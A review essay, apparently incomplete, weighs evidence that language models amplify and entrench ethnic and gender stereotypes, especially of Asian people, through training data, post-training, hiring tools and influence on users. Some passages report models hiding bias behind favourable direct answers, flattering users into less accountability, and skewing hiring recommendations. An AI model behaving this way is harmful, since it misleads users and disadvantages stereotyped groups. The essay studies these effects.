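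But the bias didn't grow steadily. When the same model learned from new biographies, the gap returned almost to where it started, perhaps because the model was getting worse at the task for everyone. The gap for rappers shrank from 15 points to 5 in the version where the gap for nurses grew. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences about gender grew at first, but after five rounds of continued biographies it had fallen to 55.6%, below where it started. Results from such a small model, trained on little besides biographies, may not apply to a large one whose corpus is mostly human-written.

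A model can also reduce a strong bias in the text it is given. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B sets of 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had it write five new ones from each instruction. They fed the results back as prompts for two more generations, ending with 6,250 instructions from each set. They didn't retrain the model, so the experiment tests only how text changes when a model repeatedly rewrites it.

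The test used low, medium and high starting shares of gendered instructions. One measure used software that compares meanings to find instructions strongly associated with typically male or female topics. The other identified stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs.

| Starting bias | Share leaning male or female, start → end | Share with stereotyped pairs, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 → 0.109 | 0.200 → 0.342 |
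| Medium | 0.180 → 0.134 | 0.467 → 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 → 0.203 | 0.542 → 0.535 |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model pulls text towards its own natural level of bias, from above or below. The first measure fits this, but the evidence is weak. A share of 0.080 is only four of the 50 starting instructions, so a couple more would have removed the increase. The high-bias text also ended well above the supposed natural level. On the second measure, bias rose in two of the three cases and barely changed in the third.

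*StereoTales* found that models rarely make a character East Asian unless asked to. If models do pull text towards their own level, training them on their own stories could make East Asian characters rarer still, while making those that remain more alike, with more of them studious and reserved. Researchers could test this by repeating the biography experiment with people of known ethnicity and tracking how often Asian people appear and how the model describes them. They would need to keep the human-only comparison to separate the effect of model-written text from that of further training.

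## Whether the bias is entrenched

A bias matters less if developers can easily train it out of a model. The argument's fourth premise is that they can't, because the bias is entrenched. That could mean any of three things:

1. The bias survives later training, such as post-training.
2. It survives changes to the training text, such as dropping a source or filtering pages more strictly.
3. It survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

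Researchers must test a model before and after later training to support the claim about that training. They need to compare several models that differ only in the text they learned from to support the claim about training text, and they have to try removing the bias to support the claim about removal. The stereotypes that current models share don't establish any of these claims, because a new model may simply learn them again from similar text.

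### How early a model learns its biases

The broadest evidence comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, in which a team at the University of California, San Diego, tested more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). The checkpoints came from three sizes of OLMo 2, from Pythia, and from a set of small models with different training text.

The team used 1,677 sentence pairs from a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 items from StereoSet. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. The table shows the CrowS-Pairs scores of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

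| Point in training | All pairs | Race | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 52.6% | 38.4% |
| After 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 55.5% | 46.3% |
| After 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 59.5% | 53.2% |
| After a shorter late round of training | 59.7% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

Almost nine-tenths of the increase in the overall score came within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining.

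That percentage overstates how quickly the model learned, because OLMo 2 1B had an unusually long training run. About 273 billion tokens make up 6.82% of that run, nearly as much text as each Pythia model was trained on in total. Token counts are a better measure of speed. OLMo 2 1B made about two-thirds of its rise in the first 21 billion tokens, and Pythia 1B made almost three-quarters of its rise in about 23 billion.

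The first row of the table also shows a problem with the benchmark. An untrained model has learned nothing about any group, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 38.4% of the nationality pairs and only 20.7% of the religion pairs. These scores must come from accidental differences in wording and length, so 50% is not a neutral value. The change in score during training is more informative, and for race it was only about seven points.

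Why do models learn stereotypes so early? The team suggests that stereotypes are common word patterns, which a model picks up along with the rest of the language. To check this, the researchers sampled each model's own corpus and calculated the pointwise mutual information of a group word *u* and a trait word *v*:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [*P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) × *P*(*v*))]

Here *P*(*u*, *v*) is how often the two words appear within 40 words of each other. As with Ng's measure for news articles, a value of 0 means they appear together as often as they would by chance.

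In one test sentence, Italy is full of "lazy" people, and its partner replaces the word with "diligent". The team subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy", and did the same for the other pairs. Then they checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more strongly where this difference was larger, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. There was no such relationship before training, but it appeared by step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training.

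This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from their training text, because it covers many groups and uses the models' own corpora, but it is only a correlation.

Early learning also doesn't make a bias permanent. When Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of Pythia's training, models of every size gave fewer stereotyped answers.

### What post-training leaves in place

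OLMo 2 1B had the same overall score before and after post-training, but its race score fell by 3.7 points and its nationality score rose by 4.6. These changes amount to 19 of 508 pairs for race and 10 of 216 for nationality, so they could be partly noise. Because sentences about Asian people could fall under either category, the overall score doesn't show whether the model's results on them changed.

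The San Diego team also measured how strongly models preferred the stereotype in StereoSet, using the average gap in log-probability between the two sentences. They compared base and post-trained versions of three small models.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

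The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three, but none of these drops is statistically significant. For OLMo 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 14.0% fall to a 7.4% rise.

The team then looked inside the models with a method called activation patching. As a model processes a sentence, each layer represents each word as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran a sentence normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the group's name, which weakened the preference for the stereotype. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but put back the original activations for one word at one layer. They calculated how much of the preference returned:

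share restored = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (original preference − noisy preference)

A layer with a value near 1 carries most of the information behind the preference. The pattern across layers was similar before and after post-training. When activations from the base model were inserted into the post-trained one, or the reverse, they restored about as much of the preference as the model's own activations did. For the group's name at the first layer, the difference was at most 0.024.

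This suggests that post-training left the internal basis of the stereotypes largely unchanged, which is not very surprising because it barely changed the models' weights. The typical similarity between the weights before and after post-training was 0.987 for Llama, 0.995 for OLMo 2 and 0.9999 for Qwen, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The first layer is also a poor place to look for a stereotype, since it probably encodes little more than which word the model has received.

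Some of the preference that survived post-training may not reflect a stereotype. In the four base models the team examined, which included Pythia, adding noise to the group's name removed between 54% and 85% of the preference on the race items. The noise may not have hidden the name completely, but part of what remained is probably a preference for common words, which Pikuliak and colleagues also found in StereoSet. There is no reason to expect post-training to change that.

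The study has other limits. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and the patching tests used models of at most 1.5 billion. Both benchmarks are about five years old and have known faults. They also measure the probability a model assigns to isolated sentences, while post-training mainly teaches a model how to behave in a conversation. The study also used BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters regardless of the question.

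### More women, same stereotypes

Post-training has a much more visible effect on stories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its base model through three stages of post-training. Each version wrote 2,400 stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told the worker's gender, and another model identified the gender from each story.

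| Stage | Odds of a female worker, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

If the base model wrote half the workers in a job as women, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise that share to 76%. The intervals overlap so much that only the increase from the base model to the fine-tuned one is clear. Part of that increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued the opening of a story while the later versions followed an instruction.

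The base model's implied share of women was already higher than the share in US labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check, so the shift did not correct a shortage of women. Post-training moved the model further from the real workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs.

Word counts in the fine-tuning examples don't explain it either. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. These counts may miss relevant patterns, such as the main character's gender in examples where the instruction doesn't specify one.

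Yet stereotypes about particular jobs persisted, and male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to go to women after every stage. Across all four versions, the odds that a worker was female were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Post-training changed how many women appeared much more than it changed which jobs they had. The older OLMo 7B that Thaler and colleagues studied also shifted towards women after fine-tuning.

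This helps reconcile the stories with the sentence tests. A model can write about many more women and still rate "nurse" as a likelier job for a woman than "carpenter". Similarly, a developer could train a model to include more Asian characters without changing the personalities it gives them.

Post-training can also introduce a new difference. When the prompts did state the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than those about men. Post-training made the stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, and those from later versions were not significantly more varied than the base model's.

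### Swapping the fine-tuning examples

Researchers can't fully separate the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning examples by following one model through its training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two by swapping the examples between models. They trained each of two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on its own instruction examples and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. Most of these are errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number in a question influence the answer, but they also include stereotyping.

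Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning examples. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But even models with the same base did not form tight groups. On a score where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by examples 0.028 and at random 0.014.

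The word "planted" can also mislead, because several biases were almost absent from the base models. One test measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much more likely a model is to accept a valid argument when its conclusion is believable. After each model was fine-tuned on its original examples, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. The base model seems to influence which biases fine-tuning brings out.

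Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. But OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in their pretraining text, so the experiment can't show that the text was responsible. They also fine-tuned the models by training only a small set of added weights, which might change a model less than full fine-tuning would. The study provides at most suggestive evidence about social stereotypes.

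### When nobody mentions race

A bias can seem to disappear when post-training fixes only the behaviour that people usually test. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found this for bias against speakers of African American English.

The main experiment used 2,019 tweets in the dialect and a translation of each into standard American English. The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference between the two versions had to come from the dialect. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly.

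When asked directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans most strongly with positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but when given only the dialect, they chose negative ones, such as "lazy". The researchers call these overt and covert stereotypes. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain the covert stereotypes.

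The covert bias also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of training on human preferences by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. The table shows how favourable the models' top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

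| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named directly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the covert ones hardly changed. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice. However, the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 used only one pair of commercial models and nine prompts, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two.

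*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. When asked whether "black" is related to things like guilt and weapons, the model agreed 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% afterwards. But when it had to match "black" and "white" with such words, the rate at which it gave the negative ones to "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased model.

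The large apparent increase in hidden racism may arise partly because the model read "black" as a colour, as the researchers' explanation implies. They looked at the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B and found that the post-trained version treated "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours, so the prompts probably failed to trigger its training against racism. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained 70B model gave the negative words to the Black names only 38.5% of the time. Some of the 91.4% may therefore reflect the ordinary use of "black" for gloomy or sinister things. "Asian" is not also a colour word, so this particular effect may not apply to Asian people.

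Dialect bias has also appeared in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate dialect and standard versions of the same tweets on 12 traits. All three models rated the standard versions more favourably on nearly every trait. The gaps were mostly small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, and larger when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half.

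Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that making the cue explicit often worsened the bias, at least in side-by-side comparisons. But Hofmann and colleagues named the group, African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect. Developers may have trained models to describe the group favorably without reducing their bias against the way some of its members write.

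Preference training may even work against African American Language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models, which score answers during this training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often rated them lower. Results vary by developer, however. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), most of six models preferred to continue a passage in the dialect with standard English, but Google's Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time. A preference for standard English is not in itself a stereotype about people who don't use it.

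### Changing the training text

The San Diego team tested whether biases survive a change of data by comparing 25 models trained on different text. All had the same design and one billion weights, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens. Some were trained on a single corpus, such as C4 or Dolma, and others on mixtures. For several, the developers had removed one source or filtered the pages more strictly.

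| Score | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 52.0% | 59.8% | 1.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 50.8% | 59.1% | 2.3 |
| StereoSet, all | 59.4% | 63.7% | 1.1 |
| StereoSet, race | 54.5% | 61.8% | 1.8 |

No recipe brought any of these scores below 50%, and most of the models had similar profiles across types of bias. Much of the variation could be chance. The team also tested ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, and their race scores on CrowS-Pairs had the same standard deviation of 2.3 points. (These models were smaller, so the comparison is rough.)

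Removing Reddit from the training data changed the overall bias scores of the model trained on Dolma only slightly, though a large discussion site might be expected to contribute a good deal of prejudice. The CrowS-Pairs score went from 56.2% to 56.3%, and the StereoSet score from 61.0% to 60.4%. The race score rose on one benchmark and fell on the other, so a researcher who used only one could have confidently drawn opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

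One recipe stood out, which used a classifier for educational pages to select a small part, labelled 3%, of a corpus called DCLM-Baseline. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, far more than a change of seed usually produces. But the StereoSet score fell by only two points, and a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, another corpus of educational pages, scored 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. A lower score could also mean that the model learned less about language, because untrained models score below 50%. Strict filtering may reduce stereotypes, but it is not yet a dependable remedy.

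All 25 recipes also drew heavily on English web text, so they probably contained many of the same stereotypes. Changing the sources is an imprecise way to remove a particular association. Edits aimed at the association itself have worked better, such as the pronoun swap in Pythia and Hu and colleagues' removal of biased sentences from partisan tweets.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that stereotypes survive developers' usual choices of sources and filters. It does not show that they would survive training on a corpus edited to weaken them, although such editing is harder for ethnicity than for pronouns.

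### Trying to remove a bias

Attempts to remove a bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings as its standard English translation. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions shrank for about half of the 12 traits and grew for others. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, although the growth was generally small. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording of the prompt and between runs.

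Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by making the post-trained model more sensitive to race, since it seemed to interpret "black" and "white" as colours. They recorded the activations for the two words in a prompt that was clearly about race and inserted them into the matching test. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this reduced the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%, still well above the 50% expected from random matching. The intervention worked best in the model's early layers.

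These were small experiments, and a large developer could use far more examples and check many more situations. Further training on sentences with swapped genders sometimes went too far and reversed BERT's link between gender and profession, which suggests that the bias can be changed. The difficulty is removing a bias everywhere without creating another one. Training that removes a stereotype from answers to one kind of question may leave it intact in answers to another.

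Ordinary post-training has already succeeded in a narrower sense. Llama's explicit agreement dropped from 49.6% to 8.1%, so users who ask directly will see far fewer racist answers. Whether the bias counts as removed depends on whether one also cares about stories, ratings and decisions in which nobody mentions race.

### What is known about Asian stereotypes

None of these studies reports a separate result for Asian people. The San Diego team's race and nationality scores combine many groups, and the other evidence is about women and men, speakers of African American English, Black and white people, or reasoning errors.

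The claim about later training has the best support of the three. Studies using several methods have found that stereotypes survive ordinary post-training, even when it changes a model's direct answers or the mix of people in its stories. The claim about training text holds for routine changes of sources but not for targeted edits. There is too little evidence to say how hard it would be for a determined developer to remove the bias.

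Stereotypes of Asian people may well follow the same pattern. The models in Törnberg's study tended to favour minority names for hiring but still stereotyped people's character, and Huang found polite stereotypes but not the crudest ones. This would be expected if developers had trained away the open insults and the best-known forms of discrimination but left the rest. However, the base models may seldom have produced the insults in the first place, and neither study compared a model with its own base version.

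Flattering stereotypes are especially likely to survive preference training, which usually compares one answer with another. A rater will probably mark down an insult but may see nothing wrong with a story about a modest, hard-working Korean engineer, because the problem appears only across many stories.

Researchers could use Olmo 3 to test directly whether the bias is entrenched. They could repeat Törnberg's name experiment on the base model and on the version from each stage of post-training, measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so that the base model could be included. If the gap in confidence between Asian and White names were as wide in the final model as in the base model, the stereotype would have survived post-training. They could then fine-tune the final model to close the gap on those questions and check whether its stories about Asian characters also changed.

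## Whether biased models worsen anti-Asian sentiment

A stereotype can survive every stage of a model's training and still have no effect on how people see or treat Asian people. For released models to make either worse, three things have to happen:

1. People encounter the stereotyped output.
2. It changes what they believe or decide.
3. The change is large enough to matter, given how many people it affects and how long it lasts.

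A model can have these effects without amplifying a stereotype, since reproducing one can still spread it. But how much it adds to people's exposure depends on what its output replaces. If someone asks a chatbot for a story instead of finding one online, and both stories feature a shy Asian programmer, that person's reading is no more stereotyped than before.

The effect of a model's bias depends heavily on how many people are exposed to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading ten stories a month with timid Asian characters lowers people's rating of Asian people as leaders by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that 2% of a chatbot's users read that many. The average rating among all users would then fall by 0.002 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. But if an employer runs every application through a model, the model's bias can affect every applicant.

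### Who sees stereotyped output

Users probably see few stereotypes of Asian people in ordinary conversations with language models. As Huang points out, most people's prompts never mention ethnicity, and hardly any of the Asian students in Huang's survey had noticed a model stereotyping. When a prompt asks for a generalisation about an ethnic group, assistants often decline to give one. When a prompt for a story leaves the characters' origins open, models seldom make anyone East Asian.

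Even if each user rarely sees biased output, many people can still be exposed to it. Guilbeault and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 400 million in 2025. If one in a thousand of them read a stereotyped description of an Asian person each week, more than 400,000 people would see one weekly.

Some users also choose an Asian character and talk to it for months. *Stereotypically Yours*, which found that models tend to make Asian companions submissive, includes interviews with 12 users of AI companions. Some expected a companion to fit stereotypes of its race, and they reacted both positively and negatively when it didn't. These users already held the stereotypes, which the model may have confirmed rather than introduced.

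Hiring software exposes people to a model's bias even when nobody asks about race, because applications include names. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. In those organisations, a person sees the model's recommendation before deciding.

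### The "Chinese virus" study

The second link, from words to attitudes, has some support from research on the news. In early March 2020, prominent Republicans and conservative media began calling the coronavirus the "Chinese virus" or "Wuhan virus". Retweets with such terms rose by 650% on 8 March, and news articles with them rose by 800% the next day. *After “The China Virus” Went Viral* (Darling-Hammond, Michaels and colleagues, 2020) examined whether bias against Asian Americans changed at the same time.

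The data come from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of unconscious bias. The test used here measures how much more easily people associate European American faces than Asian American ones with American symbols, so it captures the stereotype of Asian Americans as perpetual foreigners rather than dislike of them. Scores run from about −2 to 2, and 0 means no bias.

Among non-Asian people, the average score fell from 0.44 in 2007 to 0.28 in February 2020. The researchers compared the trend in the 26 days before 8 March with that in the 24 days starting on 8 March. They used about 4,000 tests and adjusted for age, gender, education, citizenship, politics and the day of the week.

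| Period | Change in bias per day |
|---|---|
| January 2007 to 10 February 2020 | −0.00003 |
| 11 February to 7 March 2020 | −0.0037 |
| 8 to 31 March 2020 | +0.0017 |

The change of direction in March was statistically significant, and it was much larger among the most conservative people than in any other political group. By the end of the month, bias had risen by about 0.041 points, or about 1% of the scale's four-point range. This small rise was enough to cancel more than three years of the earlier decline because that decline had been very slow.

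In the table's middle row, bias falls more than a hundred times as fast as usual, equivalent to eight years of progress in 26 days. Attitudes are unlikely to have changed that quickly. A shift in who was taking the test is a likelier explanation, and the later rise could then be partly a return to normal. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.001 to +0.005 for the daily change after 8 March. This range includes zero, so the evidence that the fall stopped is stronger than the evidence that a rise began.

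The US government also declared a national emergency the same week, and fear of disease can increase prejudice by itself. Darling-Hammond and colleagues argue that this would not explain a stronger effect among conservatives, who were more likely to follow the media that used the phrase. Their argument is reasonable, but conservatives may have reacted differently to the pandemic for other reasons.

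Even if the phrase did cause the change, it was an accusation that politicians and broadcasters repeated to millions of people during a frightening month. A chatbot that describes a Korean engineer as modest is using much milder language. The study makes it plausible that language can shift attitudes to Asian people, but it does not estimate the effect of the kind of language that models produce.

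### Experiments with AI output

Experiments give better evidence about causes, because researchers control what each participant sees. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people pick up an AI system's bias. In each trial of one experiment, participants judged whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw an AI's answer. The AI answered "more sad" about 65% of the time, although the correct rate was 50%. Before the trials with the AI, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, they did so 61.4% of the time in the first answers they gave, before seeing the AI's.

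Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no such change. But when the researchers presented those human answers as an AI's, the share of "more sad" responses rose from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last. The label alone seems to have made the answers more influential. A model that only reproduces a stereotype might therefore persuade people more than a website with the same words, at least if they trust AI on the subject. People may trust AI less on ethnicity than on a tedious visual task.

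Another experiment measured how much an algorithm's bias affects its users' judgments. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points. Their own estimates shifted by about two points, and by about five in a longer follow-up. They also underestimated the biased algorithm's influence on them. An accurate algorithm improved participants' estimates, so a model less prejudiced than its users could presumably reduce their bias.

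The experiment closest to the question of anti-Asian bias used pictures from Stable Diffusion. A hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set of faces showed a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). Between two rounds of choices, the participants looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. A control group looked at abstract fractal patterns instead.

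| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

The pictures made people choose White men more often, partly in place of Asian women. After adjusting for a small drop in the control group, people chose Asian women about 2.3 percentage points less often, but chose Asian men no less often.

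It is hard to say whether this made the participants more prejudiced against Asian women. Before seeing the AI pictures, they chose Asian women more often than the one in six expected by chance, which fits the model minority stereotype. The pictures weakened that association, but they also made Asian women seem less likely to hold a well-paid job. The experiment compared AI pictures with fractals, not with ordinary photographs, so ordinary photographs of White male managers might have had the same effect. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the change lasted.

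Guilbeault and colleagues ran a similar experiment on age and gender with 459 Americans. Some searched Google Images for pictures of people in various occupations, uploaded one for each occupation and estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. But participants chose the pictures themselves, so their existing beliefs may explain part of the gap. The experiment also tested a search engine rather than a language model. The researchers did examine ChatGPT's bias in writing and scoring résumés, but they did not show its output to participants.

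Text from language models can influence people too, though not always in the expected direction. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) tested model-written text about opioid addiction. People who read it once improved their attitudes to those with the addiction significantly more than people who read human-written text, but not significantly more than a control group who read neither. Their attitudes to the addiction itself became slightly more stigmatising than the control group's. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbot replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts.

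These experiments support the claim that AI output can change people's judgments, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether text from a language model changes attitudes toward Asian people.

### When a model recommends job applicants

A biased model can lead people to treat Asian people worse even if it doesn't worsen their attitudes toward them. For example, a recruiter may give an Asian applicant less of a chance because they followed the model's biased ranking.

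In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White men, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who rejected the fifth had to pick two candidates from one group and only one from the other. In some rounds, participants also saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had biased to varying degrees.

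| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Chance that a participant chose more White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Both groups equally | 49% |
| Usually White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Usually the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

These figures combine the three comparisons, but participants responded similarly whichever minority group they saw. Without a biased AI, they had no overall preference, so the recommendations created the bias. Even people who called the recommendations poor often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates.

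The setting made it easy to go along with the AI. Participants had four minutes, no real job was at stake, and the main candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing by following a recommendation. A manager who has to work with the new employee might be more careful, but real recruiters also skim large piles of similar applications. The study is still much stronger evidence for the second link than any of the evidence on attitudes.

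Whether Asian applicants are disadvantaged then depends on which group real models favor. Wilson and colleagues based their "usually White" recommendations on three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. In the comparison of White and Asian men, White men's résumés made up 76.5% of the top tenth for high-status jobs and 69.5% for low-status ones. The résumés' wording could explain some of this gap. The Asian candidates' résumés listed groups such as an "Asian Student Union" where the White candidates' listed only "Student Union", and an extra word unrelated to the job may weaken the match.

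A larger audit suggests the opposite. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that differed in the applicant's apparent gender and ethnicity. When the models estimated a suitable salary, the Asian versions ranked highest on average among six ethnic groups, and the White and Native American versions ranked lowest.

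This pattern varied widely between models. With the models acting as an ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups were significant in GPT-3.5, but only five in Mistral and none in Llama. The Asian versions of the résumés also mentioned an extra language, which could justify a higher salary. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicants' ethnicity, the models recognised the Asian versions almost every time but the White ones only 8% of the time. When they failed, they mostly answered that the ethnicity was unclear. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect how clearly a résumé signalled minority status. Most of the models are also old by late-2026 standards.

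One of the two audits ranked applicants for a particular job, while the other estimated pay without reference to a specific vacancy. Törnberg's ratings were similarly split, as models tended to rate people with minority names as more hireable but people with Asian names as less suited to leadership. Knowledge at Wharton describes another audit in which models rated job candidates differently depending on whether the application materials described them as Black, Hispanic, Asian or White. So models treat applicants differently by ethnicity, but they don't consistently disadvantage Asian applicants. None of these studies followed real applicants to see who got the job.

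### How a flattering stereotype does harm

The stereotype that leads a model to estimate a high salary for an Asian engineer can later hurt that engineer's chances of promotion. *Privileged but not in Power* (Chow, 2023) draws on interviews with 57 Asian American technology workers and cites research showing that Asian Americans are the racial group least likely to become executives in the industry. Employers often assume they have the personality of a good individual contributor rather than a manager. A model that described Asian employees as intelligent but unassertive could give managers another reason to pass them over.

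The stereotype can also hide problems. Yi and colleagues surveyed 314 Asian and Asian American students during the pandemic. Those who believed more strongly that Asian Americans face few racial barriers reported seeing less discrimination against other Asian people. The belief may have kept them from noticing it, or they may have held the belief because they had seen little. Yi and colleagues also cite earlier studies that link this belief to greater distress and less willingness to seek mental health help. A chatbot that responded as if an Asian student were coping well could make these problems worse, although nobody seems to have tested that.

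People can also absorb stereotypes of their own group from a model. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), members of stereotyped groups spent 45 minutes trying to get harmful answers out of language models. Some came to believe the models' discriminatory statements about their own group, partly because they thought the models were more intelligent than people. Their exposure was unusually concentrated, since they were deliberately provoking such answers.

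Praise can lead to hostility most directly by causing resentment. Chow cites studies in which stereotypes of Asian Americans as intelligent and hard-working provoked jealousy and hostility, and in which people who saw them as highly competent also felt threatened by them. A model that kept presenting Asian people as having the best jobs could therefore worsen sentiment even if it never insulted them. Research on people gives some support to each step, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence using a model's output.

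### Other causes of hostility

Language models are unlikely to have caused the best-documented recent wave of anti-Asian hostility in the United States. Darling-Hammond and colleagues report that the campaign group Stop AAPI Hate counted 2,583 acts of discrimination and hate crimes related to COVID-19 between 19 March and early August 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years later. The pandemic and the politicians who blamed China for it are much more likely causes.

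Such counts include only what people choose to report, so they rise when more people hear about the campaign. The 2020 figure also predates the popularity of chatbots, so it can't show whether hostility has grown or shrunk since then. Even a current count would leave the cause uncertain, because relations with China, immigration policy and the memory of the pandemic were also changing as chatbots spread. Any of these might be responsible for a rise in hostility, and models might be slowing the improvement even if hostility fell.

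A good test of whether biased models worsen anti-Asian sentiment would compare similar people who have seen different amounts of stereotyped output. Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who avoid chatbots wouldn't work, since the two groups probably differ in age, education and politics.

### An experiment that would test the premise

Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to use different versions of a writing assistant for a month. All versions would include Asian characters equally often and write equally well, but they would differ in how they portrayed those characters:

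| Version | Portrayal of Asian characters | Source that participants are told |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Same mix of traits as other characters | AI |
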